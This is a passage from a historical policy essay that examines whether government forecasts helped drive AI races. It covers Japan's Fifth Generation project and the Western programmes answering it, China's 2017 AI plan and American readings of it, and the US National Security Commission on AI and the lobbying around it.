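Kahn's stated reasons for the programme changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan, which he believed would outspend the United States five to one on comparable AI technology. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat. DARPA's founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), budgeted $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and estimated about $600 million over five years. Its summary justifies the programme by military needs and does not mention Japan. The first applications were to be a driverless vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots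 and a system for managing naval battles. The programme's scale stayed roughly the same while its justification changed, so Kahn probably did not need the Japanese forecast to think of it.

DARPA may have needed the Japanese threat to get money for its computing programme. Its director, Robert Cooper, and Kahn both went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper nevertheless used the threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and later said that he had gone to Japan to gather material for that argument. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested. Congress approved the programme that December.

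Much of the alarm in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who had visited Japan and warned that it was about to dominate AI, an American invention. Their magazine article of the same title (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) framed the contest in military terms, opening with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's teaching that knowledge is power in war. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the agencies that could respond. Other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little". He may have been sincere, but his interest in the outcome made him a poor source for Congress on how serious the threat was.

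American companies organised their own response. William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called industry leaders together in early 1982, partly because researchers had raised the alarm about Japan. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which rival firms shared the cost of long-range research. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. Many of the founding companies did not want government money, with its paperwork and interference. Congress helped by reducing the damages that firms in such ventures could face under competition law. The forecast therefore affected private investment and the law as well as public budgets.

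### Alvey and ESPRIT

The British case shows more clearly what might have happened without the forecast, because officials had planned a cut only weeks before it. According to Keliher, in September 1981 the engineering board of the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, planned to reduce its microelectronics spending by 25 per cent over five years. To stop this, Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, a government research centre, decided to propose a large national programme instead of simply defending the old budget. Thomas had suggested a similar idea earlier that year.

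A British delegation returned from Tokyo convinced that the Japanese were serious. In January 1982 all six delegates joined a four-day workshop led by Clarke. The workshop proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the only focus. Keliher writes that by then a dispute about research funds had become Britain's response to Japan.

The government asked John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, to chair a committee on the proposal. *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) described the committee as a response to the Japanese programme. Its members raised the proposal's total to about £350 million but moved the emphasis away from Japan's main subject, increasing software engineering from £30 million to £70 million and cutting AI research from £30 million to £26 million. An industrialist told Keliher that, for the chip section, his team had largely edited a draft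 already written for a European programme. The Japanese forecast gave British firms an occasion to ask for help with work that many of them already wanted to do.

In February 1983 Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the House of Commons that he was still considering the Alvey committee's report (Hansard, 1983). The government finally offered £200 million and left industry to find the rest. The offer was notable because Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to stop trying to pick industrial winners, although it had already rescued ICL, the main British computer maker, in 1981. The forecast probably made it easier to set that promise aside. The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* explains the timing in more domestic terms, saying that quarrels between departments and between universities and industry had held Britain back until Alvey's committee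 broke the deadlock.

Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived the European Strategic Programme of Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT) in 1979, before Japan announced its Fifth Generation plan, though writers often list ESPRIT among the responses to it. He was worried about Europe's shrinking market share and its technology gap with both the United States and Japan. Twelve large manufacturers helped design the programme and submitted their final proposal in May 1982. The European Community approved the programme in 1984, with about 750 million ECU (the Community's unit of account) for the first five years. The Japanese announcement may have helped it win approval.

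| Programme | Dates | Money | Position before October 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | About £700 million planned; just over ¥50 billion spent | MITI study group had prepared it |
| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion spent | Kahn already seeking larger budgets |
| MCC, US companies | 1983–2000 | About $300 million in first eight years | No plan yet |
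| Alvey, UK | 1983–1990 | £350 million, of which £200 million public | Cuts planned; researchers resisting them |
| ESPRIT, European Community | From 1984 | About 750 million ECU in public money for first five years | Conceived in 1979 |

At 1992 exchange rates, Strategic Computing cost about two and a half times as much as the Japanese project. The comparison is rough because the American programme was broader and Japanese companies also funded their own research.

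### What the programmes produced

Japanese researchers built working prototypes of parallel inference machines and advanced logic programming, but the project failed commercially. Ordinary workstations and personal computers soon ran faster than the specialised hardware. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. He writes that before 1981, European universities and companies had little contact, even within a single country.

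Strategic Computing never produced the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. Roland and Shiman describe some successes, including speech recognition and planning software for the navy. Supporters said that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the programme spent on AI. But DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant. By the end of the 1980s managers had turned to faster machines for scientific calculation and let the original programme fade away without a public accounting.

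Kahn had identified one of the technical obstacles in his May 1983 draft. Programmers can divide a regular numerical calculation among processors before it starts. Reasoning with symbols is harder to divide because nobody knows in advance which rules will matter, so the computer has to divide the work as it runs. Today's AI also relies on highly parallel chips, but they mostly perform numerical calculations for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of deriving conclusions from hand-written rules.

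The planners also overlooked the personal computer. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and the commercial market soon paid for far more research than DARPA could. In a 1984 report for the Pentagon, the software expert Frederick Brooks doubted that AI was ready and recommended powerful small computers, which market forces were already improving. His forecast was better than Kahn's, but the money had already gone to Kahn's programme.

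### Why the race faded

The most obvious reason for the slowdown is disappointing technology. By the late 1980s neither side had a machine alarming enough to make the other spend more. An American deficit-reduction law of 1985 also led to heavy cuts in Strategic Computing, partly because President Reagan protected missile defence. The weak technology and the budget cuts would each have slowed the programme whatever Japan did.

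The rivals were also allies and business partners. When MITI announced the plan, ICL was negotiating with Japan's Fujitsu over its survival. In October 1985, according to an answer in Hansard (1985), managers from the Japanese project visited Britain in return for a visit led by the Alvey programme. American officials worried about losing markets and depending on Japanese chips for weapons. But they had little reason to fear a Japanese attack, so losing this race would have been expensive without seeming to threaten the country's survival, as losing one to the Soviet Union might have.

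Openness restrained spending less than one might expect, because reliable information about a rival does not help much when the people who have it gain from the alarm. Biggs's account of bank runs suggests that a mistaken belief does little damage when people can check it. Cooper and Kahn checked and found the threat exaggerated, but they also wanted a larger budget, and Congress still heard about the threat.

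MITI does not seem to have increased spending on the Fifth Generation in response to the Western programmes, and the project's total spending was far below the planned figure. In terms of Richardson's equations, Western governments reacted to Japan with little reaction in return, so the two sides did not keep driving up each other's spending.

### How far the forecast came true

Whether the forecast helped cause a race depends on the country. Competition in chips and computers was well under way before October 1981. France had launched a five-year plan worth £225 million in 1979, and the Pentagon had started a military chip programme the same year. Competition in machine intelligence was much less developed, and the Tokyo conference did much to start it. The forecast influenced decisions in London and Washington.

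It is harder to tell how much more Western governments spent because of Japan's forecast. The British evidence is the strongest, since a planned cut turned into a national programme within two years, though Clarke and Thomas might have won some money without the forecast. In Washington, Reagan was raising defence spending rapidly and Kahn was already a persuasive advocate, so DARPA's computing budget would probably have grown anyway, but by less. The forecast had little influence on ESPRIT. The timing of these programmes is also partly explained by cheaper, denser chips and early commercial interest in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, which encouraged researchers in several countries to believe that intelligent machines were close.

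The forecast was therefore partly self-fulfilling where spending was concerned, since governments that expected a contest over intelligent computers paid for one. Its technical predictions failed because belief and money could not make parallel inference practical within ten years. In Merton's example, by contrast, fear alone was enough to ruin the bank.

Feigenbaum's warning that Japan would take the lead in AI did not come true either. The American advantage over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, possibly because the warning prompted Congress to act. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with many other programmes and companies. They also note that some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong approach before the United States responded. If so, Japan would have fallen short even if Congress had ignored the warning.

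## American AI reports of 2016 and China's national plan of 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The White House had released two reports on AI the previous October, and since late 2014 Pentagon officials had said openly that they wanted new technology to keep American forces ahead of China and Russia. In the 1980s a Japanese forecast had helped American officials get money from Congress. This time Chinese officers and engineers closely studied American forecasts.

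### The Pentagon's Third Offset strategy

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a programme of military research called the Defense Innovation Initiative on 15 November 2014. His reasons, according to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014), were the rise of China and Russia, uncertain budgets, and the Pentagon's need for private companies' expertise. The research was to cover robotics, autonomous systems, big data and 3D printing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* quotes him as expecting the initiative's effect on the defence budget to grow as it matured.

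The initiative included the Third Offset strategy, which Hagel's deputy, Bob Work, explained two months later in a speech published as *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. In the 1950s President Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. He could not afford them, so he relied on nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear forces, and the Pentagon turned to highly accurate conventional weapons. Work wanted a third advantage because, he said, the American lead was "steadily eroding" while Russia and China fielded advanced weapons very quickly.

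The strategy therefore rested on an official forecast that the United States would lose its superiority unless it acted. AI became central to the strategy only gradually. Most of the promising technologies Work listed in January 2015 were hardware, such as undersea drones, railguns and lasers. *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (2015) reports that by December he was calling for weapons that "learn" in real time. In October 2016 an article from NDU Press (2016), the publishing arm of the Pentagon's National Defense University, put learning machines at the centre of the strategy. It also warned that any American advantage would be temporary because Russia and China were investing in autonomous weapons.

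Work had reason to want rivals to hear about American weapons, because deterrence works only if the other side knows about them. In his speech he recalled a 1982 test in New Mexico of missiles that scattered small anti-tank weapons. He said that the Soviets were watching and that their generals concluded such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones. In March 2016 he said that competition between great powers aimed at deterrence, not war, according to Pellerin (2016), in *Work*. Work hoped that knowing about American weapons would make Beijing more cautious, but under the security dilemma Chinese leaders could just as easily have decided to build similar ones.

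### The White House reports of October 2016

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, is mainly about health, transport, jobs, fairness and safety. It judges machines very unlikely to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. It also cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

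The report recommends that the government monitor AI in other countries for early warning of changes that might affect American policy. But its chapter on international affairs names no rival and calls for more joint research with foreign governments. It lists Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy as countries with which American officials had already discussed AI. Apart from leaving China off this list, the chapter does nothing to suggest that China is a competitor.

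The companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. It was somewhat more competitive, saying that the United States must invest in long-term research "to maintain a world leadership position". Its charts of journal articles on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress in AI, showed that the United States no longer published the most. The plan interpreted this as a sign that research was becoming more global, but journalists saw a race. The South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, reprinted from The Washington Post, said that China was edging ahead in a race to become the top world power in AI.

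A third report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed in December and dealt with the economic effects of AI.

The White House reports alone would have given a Chinese reader little to fear. But on 28 October, about two weeks after the first two appeared, Work spoke at a Washington conference about the danger of losing to "pacing competitors" such as Russia and China (USNI News, 2016). Foreign analysts had to decide whether the civilian reports and the Pentagon's speeches were parts of one policy.

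### China's plan

The State Council finished its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina published an English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan sets targets for three dates.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
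| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Because it sets these dates, the plan counts as an official forecast. A Caixin Global headline, *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), put general leadership five years earlier than the plan did. Transformer reports that the plan's targets soon alarmed American technology and defence circles.

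The plan's opening survey calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It says that the major developed countries are adopting AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and that China must seize the initiative. The survey does not name the United States, but *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), from the state broadcaster, explains the 2020 target as reaching the level of leading countries "like the US". The planners admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and was short of top researchers.

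Competition is only one of the reasons China's 2017 plan gives for developing AI. The plan also aims to find a new source of growth for a slowing economy, improve care for an ageing population and monitor threats to social stability more closely. It calls for the market to lead and for companies to choose which technologies to develop, but it also calls for AI to support military command decisions, military simulations and defence equipment.

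### What Chinese military writers made of the American documents

The best evidence of how Chinese strategists read the American documents is political scientist Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, published in the journal International Affairs in 2025. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. He reviewed them all and used software to count words. Most of the authors worked for military institutes, universities and companies, and they included officers and defence engineers.

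The first article, from 1988, described American software for helping managers make decisions and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015. Output then rose quickly, though the search found no more than about 25 articles in any year. Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. Writers also discussed Russia, Japan, Israel and several European countries, mostly to see what China could learn from them.

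Many of the authors thought that the United States was using the Third Offset to widen its lead over China and Russia. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others" and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University had argued in 2016 that an army that falls behind in mechanisation can catch up by buying new equipment. But he feared that an army that fell behind in intelligent weapons might never catch up, because a war might not give it enough time. This is close to the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which also makes restraint look dangerous.

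The White House reports alarmed some of these writers too. Zeng says that many Chinese strategists took the reports as a sign that Washington intended to make AI a national strategy, and that China quickly copied the approach. A 2020 article said the US military had released the civilian research plan, and listed it alongside drone swarms and intelligent missiles. If this confusion was common, the White House's peaceful language did little to reassure the Chinese military.

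These articles are weaker evidence about decisions. Zeng points out that they do not represent the Chinese military's official position and that he did not examine internal documents. The three articles he cites for the "signal" reading date from 2017 and 2018, so they probably came too late to influence a plan completed in July 2017. People who choose to write about military AI also tend to favour it, and some, like Wang, worked for companies that could expect to profit from it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022, in one of the few sceptical articles, that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces.

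The word counts also lack a baseline. The United States has the world's most powerful armed forces and publishes a great deal about them, so Chinese articles on submarines or military logistics might mention the country just as often. The rise after 2015 is more informative, because something must have made military AI more interesting then. The timing fits both the Third Offset and advances in the technology.

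### Copying and fear

Soon after the Chinese plan came out, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Allen and Kania, 2017) compared it with the American reports and found the same main recommendations in both: more long-term research, cooperation between government and companies, more training of specialists, and preparation for risks such as lost jobs. Allen and Kania joked that the Chinese authors might have had the White House reports on their desks. A New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, quotes a similar view that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

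The resemblance is suggestive, but almost any government that asked experts in 2016 how to promote AI would have received a similar list. The most distinctive part of the Chinese plan, its dated targets for the size of the AI industry, has no counterpart in the American research plan, which set priorities and left federal agencies to pursue them within their own budgets. Allen and Kania also had a reason to stress the resemblance, since they wanted to shame the Trump administration into reviving Obama's policy.

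If Chinese officials did copy the reports, fear was not necessarily their motive. A government that spends on AI because it thinks a rival may use AI against it would spend less if it trusted the rival. A government that copies a foreign policy because it looks sensible might do so even if it were certain that the other country meant no harm.

Copying alone therefore does not amount to an AI race. British officials in the 1980s copied Japan's way of organising research while worrying about Japanese competition, so imitation and fear of a rival can coexist. Copying can also spread caution. The Chinese plan calls for ethical rules and safety assessments, and Zeng hopes that China will follow American examples, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. However, the country being copied may see the imitation as a challenge and become frightened.

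Fear is more evident in the military articles than in the national plan, though Zeng finds as much admiration as alarm in the articles. Most of the writers wanted to narrow the gap with the United States, not overtake it. Zeng still warns that fears of a race have led both countries to invest more in military AI and could become self-fulfilling.

### AlphaGo and earlier Chinese plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. The match caused a sensation in China, and some foreign analysts called it the country's "Sputnik moment". Military researchers paid attention too. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles in Zeng's study explains how AlphaGo works and what armies might do with the same methods.

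AlphaGo is a plausible common cause of the American reports and the Chinese plan. The White House announced a working group on AI two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the American research plan lists the victory among the technology's milestones. Some of the Chinese alarm that followed the reports may therefore have been a reaction to AlphaGo rather than to the reports. Because AlphaGo belonged to an American company, it could have alarmed Chinese strategists about American power even without an official forecast.

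Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives more weight to AlphaGo's later defeat of Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, and notes that the national plan appeared less than two months afterwards. But the State Council completed the plan about six weeks after the match, and a document covering everything from basic theory to industrial targets probably takes much longer to draft. Ke's defeat may have increased public support for the plan, but can hardly have prompted it.

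| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the initiative behind the Third Offset |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | White House announces AI working group; Chinese ministries issue three-year AI programme |
| October 2016 | White House releases two AI reports |
| March 2017 | Canada announces a national AI strategy |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China releases its national plan |

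The Chinese government was already promoting AI before the White House reports. The 2017 plan refers to a three-year programme for AI and the internet that ministries had issued in May 2016, and to research projects on intelligent manufacturing. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* mentions an even earlier spike in Chinese research output, around 2009. By early 2017 researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted at a major AI conference that Americans had long dominated, according to *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017).

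Canada's strategy also suggests that the technology was driving governments to act. Canada announced its strategy four months before China released its plan, even though Canada had no part in the rivalry between China and the United States. Canadian officials may have read the American reports as well, but they had no reason to fear them.

Economic aims, rather than a response to Washington, could explain much of the Chinese plan. Investors and companies in China were already enthusiastic about AI. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes self-driving car projects at seemingly every mid-sized technology company and advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers, in the 2017 plan and since, have wanted to use AI throughout the economy and have not made AGI their goal. If so, the plan was weak evidence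 of a race towards the most advanced systems, however American readers interpreted it.

Foreign threats were also useful to Chinese leaders at home. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the government's concern for its own survival make the message persuasive, and rivalry with other great powers strengthens it. Zeng warns that the same message could turn Chinese AI inward and damage the industry it is meant to help. On this account, American documents gave Beijing useful arguments for a policy it already favoured.

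### How much the American documents added

The first question of the causal test seems to have different answers for civilian and military competition. Chinese companies and universities were already trying to catch up in civilian AI before the American documents appeared. Open discussion of military AI was rare before 2015, so the Third Offset came early enough to have influenced it.

The Third Offset shaped American decisions, since Work described new spending in the Pentagon's next budget request. The White House reports had less effect at home. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. The reports recommended a steady increase, but the Trump administration soon proposed cutting AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent, to $175 million. If the reports influenced Chinese planners, they therefore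 did so through their statements about American intentions rather than their effect on spending.

Chinese strategists clearly noticed the American documents, but it is much less certain that the Chinese government did more because of them. Given the earlier programme and the size of its industry, China would almost certainly have had some national AI policy anyway. The White House reports may have led officials to issue a plan sooner, or to give it the State Council's authority instead of leaving it to ministries. Drafts and minutes from between October 2016 and July 2017 could show whether they did, but no such records appear to be public. The Third Offset is more likely to have caused a response based on fear, but the evidence for this is a rise in articles, and military spending decisions would be better evidence.

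## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

American readers took China's 2017 plan as the start of a race, and in 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on a response. In March 2021 the commission predicted that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. It had drafted laws to prevent this, and Congress passed dozens of them. The link between this forecast and American decisions is unusually well documented, but there is much less evidence of its effect on China.

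### How Washington read the Chinese plan

Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that American press coverage treated the plan as a "Sputnik moment". She thinks Americans mistook a wish list for a worked-out strategy. China still saw itself as an underdog in AI, and much of the plan depended on local governments, which were competing with one another for central funds rather than with the United States. Washington had few independent AI experts and few people with first-hand knowledge of China, so few people challenged the alarming interpretation.

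Part of the disagreement is about translation. Chinese has no articles, so the plan's goal for 2030 could be to become "the" primary centre of AI or "a" primary centre. Siegel, who is not a translation specialist, leaves the question open. She also cites Carson Elmgren's argument that a phrase some Americans read as AGI more likely meant general-purpose models, since it appears deep in a passage on basic research. But even in the milder translation, China intended to catch up with the United States, and a trade war was already making relations worse.

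Some companies encouraged the alarm. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer. Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

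Talk of an AI race was also fairly new. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding noted in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and by then returned more than 50,000. The idea was already popular when the commission began work, so the commission cannot have invented it.

### The commission's members

Congress set up the commission in the defence act for fiscal 2019 and asked it for advice on competitiveness, research, the workforce, military risks, ethics and international cooperation, without naming China. Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, counts more than 600 mentions of China in the commission's final report.

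Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who, by Siegel's account, had essentially suggested the commission himself. His deputy was Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset strategy at the Pentagon. Other members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, which the government would need more of if it took the commission's advice.

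The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the commission for access to its records and meetings. EPIC says that none of the plenary or working-group meetings in the first year were open to the public. The commission later streamed five plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The missile estimates of 1960, by contrast, had included the Army's dissent.

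### A ten-year warning

The central forecast in NSCAI's *Final Report* is that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" as the leader in AI within a decade if current trends do not change. The commissioners also thought the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the same period unless they adopted AI faster. Both predictions are conditional, so American action could make them self-defeating.

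In their summary, the commissioners based the forecast on China's declared aims, resources and organisation. They also pointed to American weakness, above all an almost complete reliance on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. This is evidence that China wanted to overtake the United States and had the means to try. But the summary does not measure how fast the gap was closing, which readers would need to know to judge whether ten years was a reasonable estimate. The commissioners also warned of a "window of vulnerability", a phrase familiar from the exaggerated fears about Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

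The commission wanted much more public money for AI. VentureBeat reports that the commission called $40 billion a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending.

| Subject | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | Double funding every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending far below the target |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year | Request of about $1.8 billion for all Pentagon AI in 2024 |
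| Chip manufacturing | Public money and incentives for several sources of advanced chips | $52.7 billion and a 25 per cent tax credit in 2022 |
| Microelectronics | Stay at least two generations of chips ahead of China | Broad chip controls from October 2022 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Export controls coordinated with allies | Included in the same controls |
| Nuclear weapons | Affirm that only humans can authorise their use, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control in November 2024 |

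The commission favoured speed, but it also proposed talks with rivals on how AI might destabilise a crisis. It still opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

### What the commission changed

The wording of American laws is the best evidence of the commission's influence. According to Northrop, 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022. Schmidt said in 2021, in remarks quoted by the conservative outlet The Blaze, that the commissioners had decided to write "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". The count of 54 does not show how much money the provisions involved, but few official forecasters have had so much of their own drafting enacted.

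The commission began issuing recommendations in 2019, and according to NSCAI, Congress had already adopted several of them in the defence act for fiscal 2021 before the final report appeared in March 2021. Simple comparisons of American law before and after the report are therefore unreliable, because the commission may also have influenced earlier laws.

The commission had less success with research budgets. Doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026 would have meant $2 billion in 2022 and $8 billion in 2024. Congress never provided money on that scale. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $0.8 billion for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Transformer describes the commission's proposal as a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. If the target was $8 billion, the starting point was about $1.6 billion. That is twice the Pentagon's 2021 request, so the two figures probably cover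 different programmes. Even so, the Pentagon seems to have asked for much less than the commission wanted.

Later defence budgets are harder to compare. The Pentagon again requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2025. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a wider category that covers drones as well as their software. The war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for that increase than the commission's report, written a year before Russia's full-scale invasion.

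The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the largest measure that people attribute to the commission. Kannan and Feldgoise put its chip funding at $39 billion for manufacturing, $11 billion for research and $2.7 billion for other purposes. But manufacturers were asking for such help before the commission's final report. In September 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2020) argued for $20 billion to $50 billion in grants and tax breaks, partly on grounds of national security. SIA (2025) also says that officials conceived the programme, and Congress authorised it, during the first Trump administration. A worldwide chip shortage in 2021 then gave Congress a reason to act that had little to do with AI.

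The commission's role in passing the CHIPS Act is better documented than any role in originating its subsidies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* traces the history of the Endless Frontier Act, a proposal for $100 billion in technology funding that was later combined with the chip subsidies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in 2019 that Schmidt had given him input on an early version. Senator Michael Bennet said in 2021 that his amendments drew on the commission's recommendations. Schmidt told a newspaper that the commission had "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate, but he had reason to exaggerate. The subsidies would probably have passed without the commission, perhaps with less emphasis on China.

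People carried the commission's ideas into government as well. Jason Matheny, a commissioner, joined the Biden administration, and so did Chris McGuire, who had served under Schmidt at the commission. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the 2022 chip controls to a small group including Matheny. This may reflect the commission's influence, but Matheny had studied catastrophic risks at Oxford before he joined the commission and may already have held the same views. When the commission closed, about a dozen of its staff moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Schmidt set up to continue its work.

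### Who gained from the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, attributes much of the race story's success to lobbying. An article in Transformer, based largely on their research, describes companies using the story first to resist regulation and then to win defence work. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data-analysis firm Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. The contracts show that these firms had a motive to spread the story, but they do not prove that it worked, because the Pentagon may have hired the firms because it needed their software.

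The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, keeps a timeline of American talk about an AI arms race since 2017. In text placed in the record of a House hearing, AI Now Institute (2025) identifies three areas in which companies used the race to seek favourable treatment: competition law, data privacy and public funding for AI. Schmidt said in 2022 that antitrust was a domestic matter and that "the real issue" was to compete against China and win. But the race could also justify breaking up large companies. In an executive order, the Biden administration argued that a more competitive technology industry would best serve the national interest.

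Better evidence that the story influenced politicians comes from people who used it. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen describing how policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their tone when he mentioned China. It also reports that Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, ruled out supporting any meaningful regulation of AI so that the United States would keep its technological dominance. Andreessen was an interested party describing his own persuasiveness. Scalise's position matters more because he could help decide which bills reached a vote.

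Schmidt also had money at stake. He owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Google's parent company in 2022, and Newsio counts more than 50 investments in AI companies by him and entities connected to him while he was chairman. Northrop found no evidence that the government favoured his companies, and one colleague called him "100 percent sincere". Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* lists a $17 million investment by his foundation in 2019 among his interests in China. In a 2022 essay, Schmidt wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities and that the US and China should continue to collaborate in some areas. Like Feigenbaum in the 1980s, he may well have believed his warning even though he stood to gain from it.

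In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes beyond the charge of self-interest and says that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance. His claim seems right about superintelligence, which was not a goal of the Chinese plan. It is less convincing about military AI, because Hu Xiaofeng and other Chinese military writers feared falling behind before the commission existed.

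### The commission's defence and its record so far

Schmidt answered such criticism by saying that China had announced its intentions. He told Northrop to consider "what China has already said or is doing", and warned that research leadership lost to China would probably not return. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said the competition was about values and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible use. The commissioners argued that delay would leave the next generation of Americans with outdated tools against a modern opponent.

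This argument, like the one Biggs makes about depositors, depends on one error being worse than the other. If China was racing, American inaction could be disastrous, but if it was not, an unnecessary research programme would only waste money. The argument holds only if American action has no effect on China. In their summary, the commissioners considered how autonomous weapons might escalate a crisis, but not whether an American campaign to win the competition would make China compete harder. Nicholson's railway memorandum of 1903 had a similar gap.

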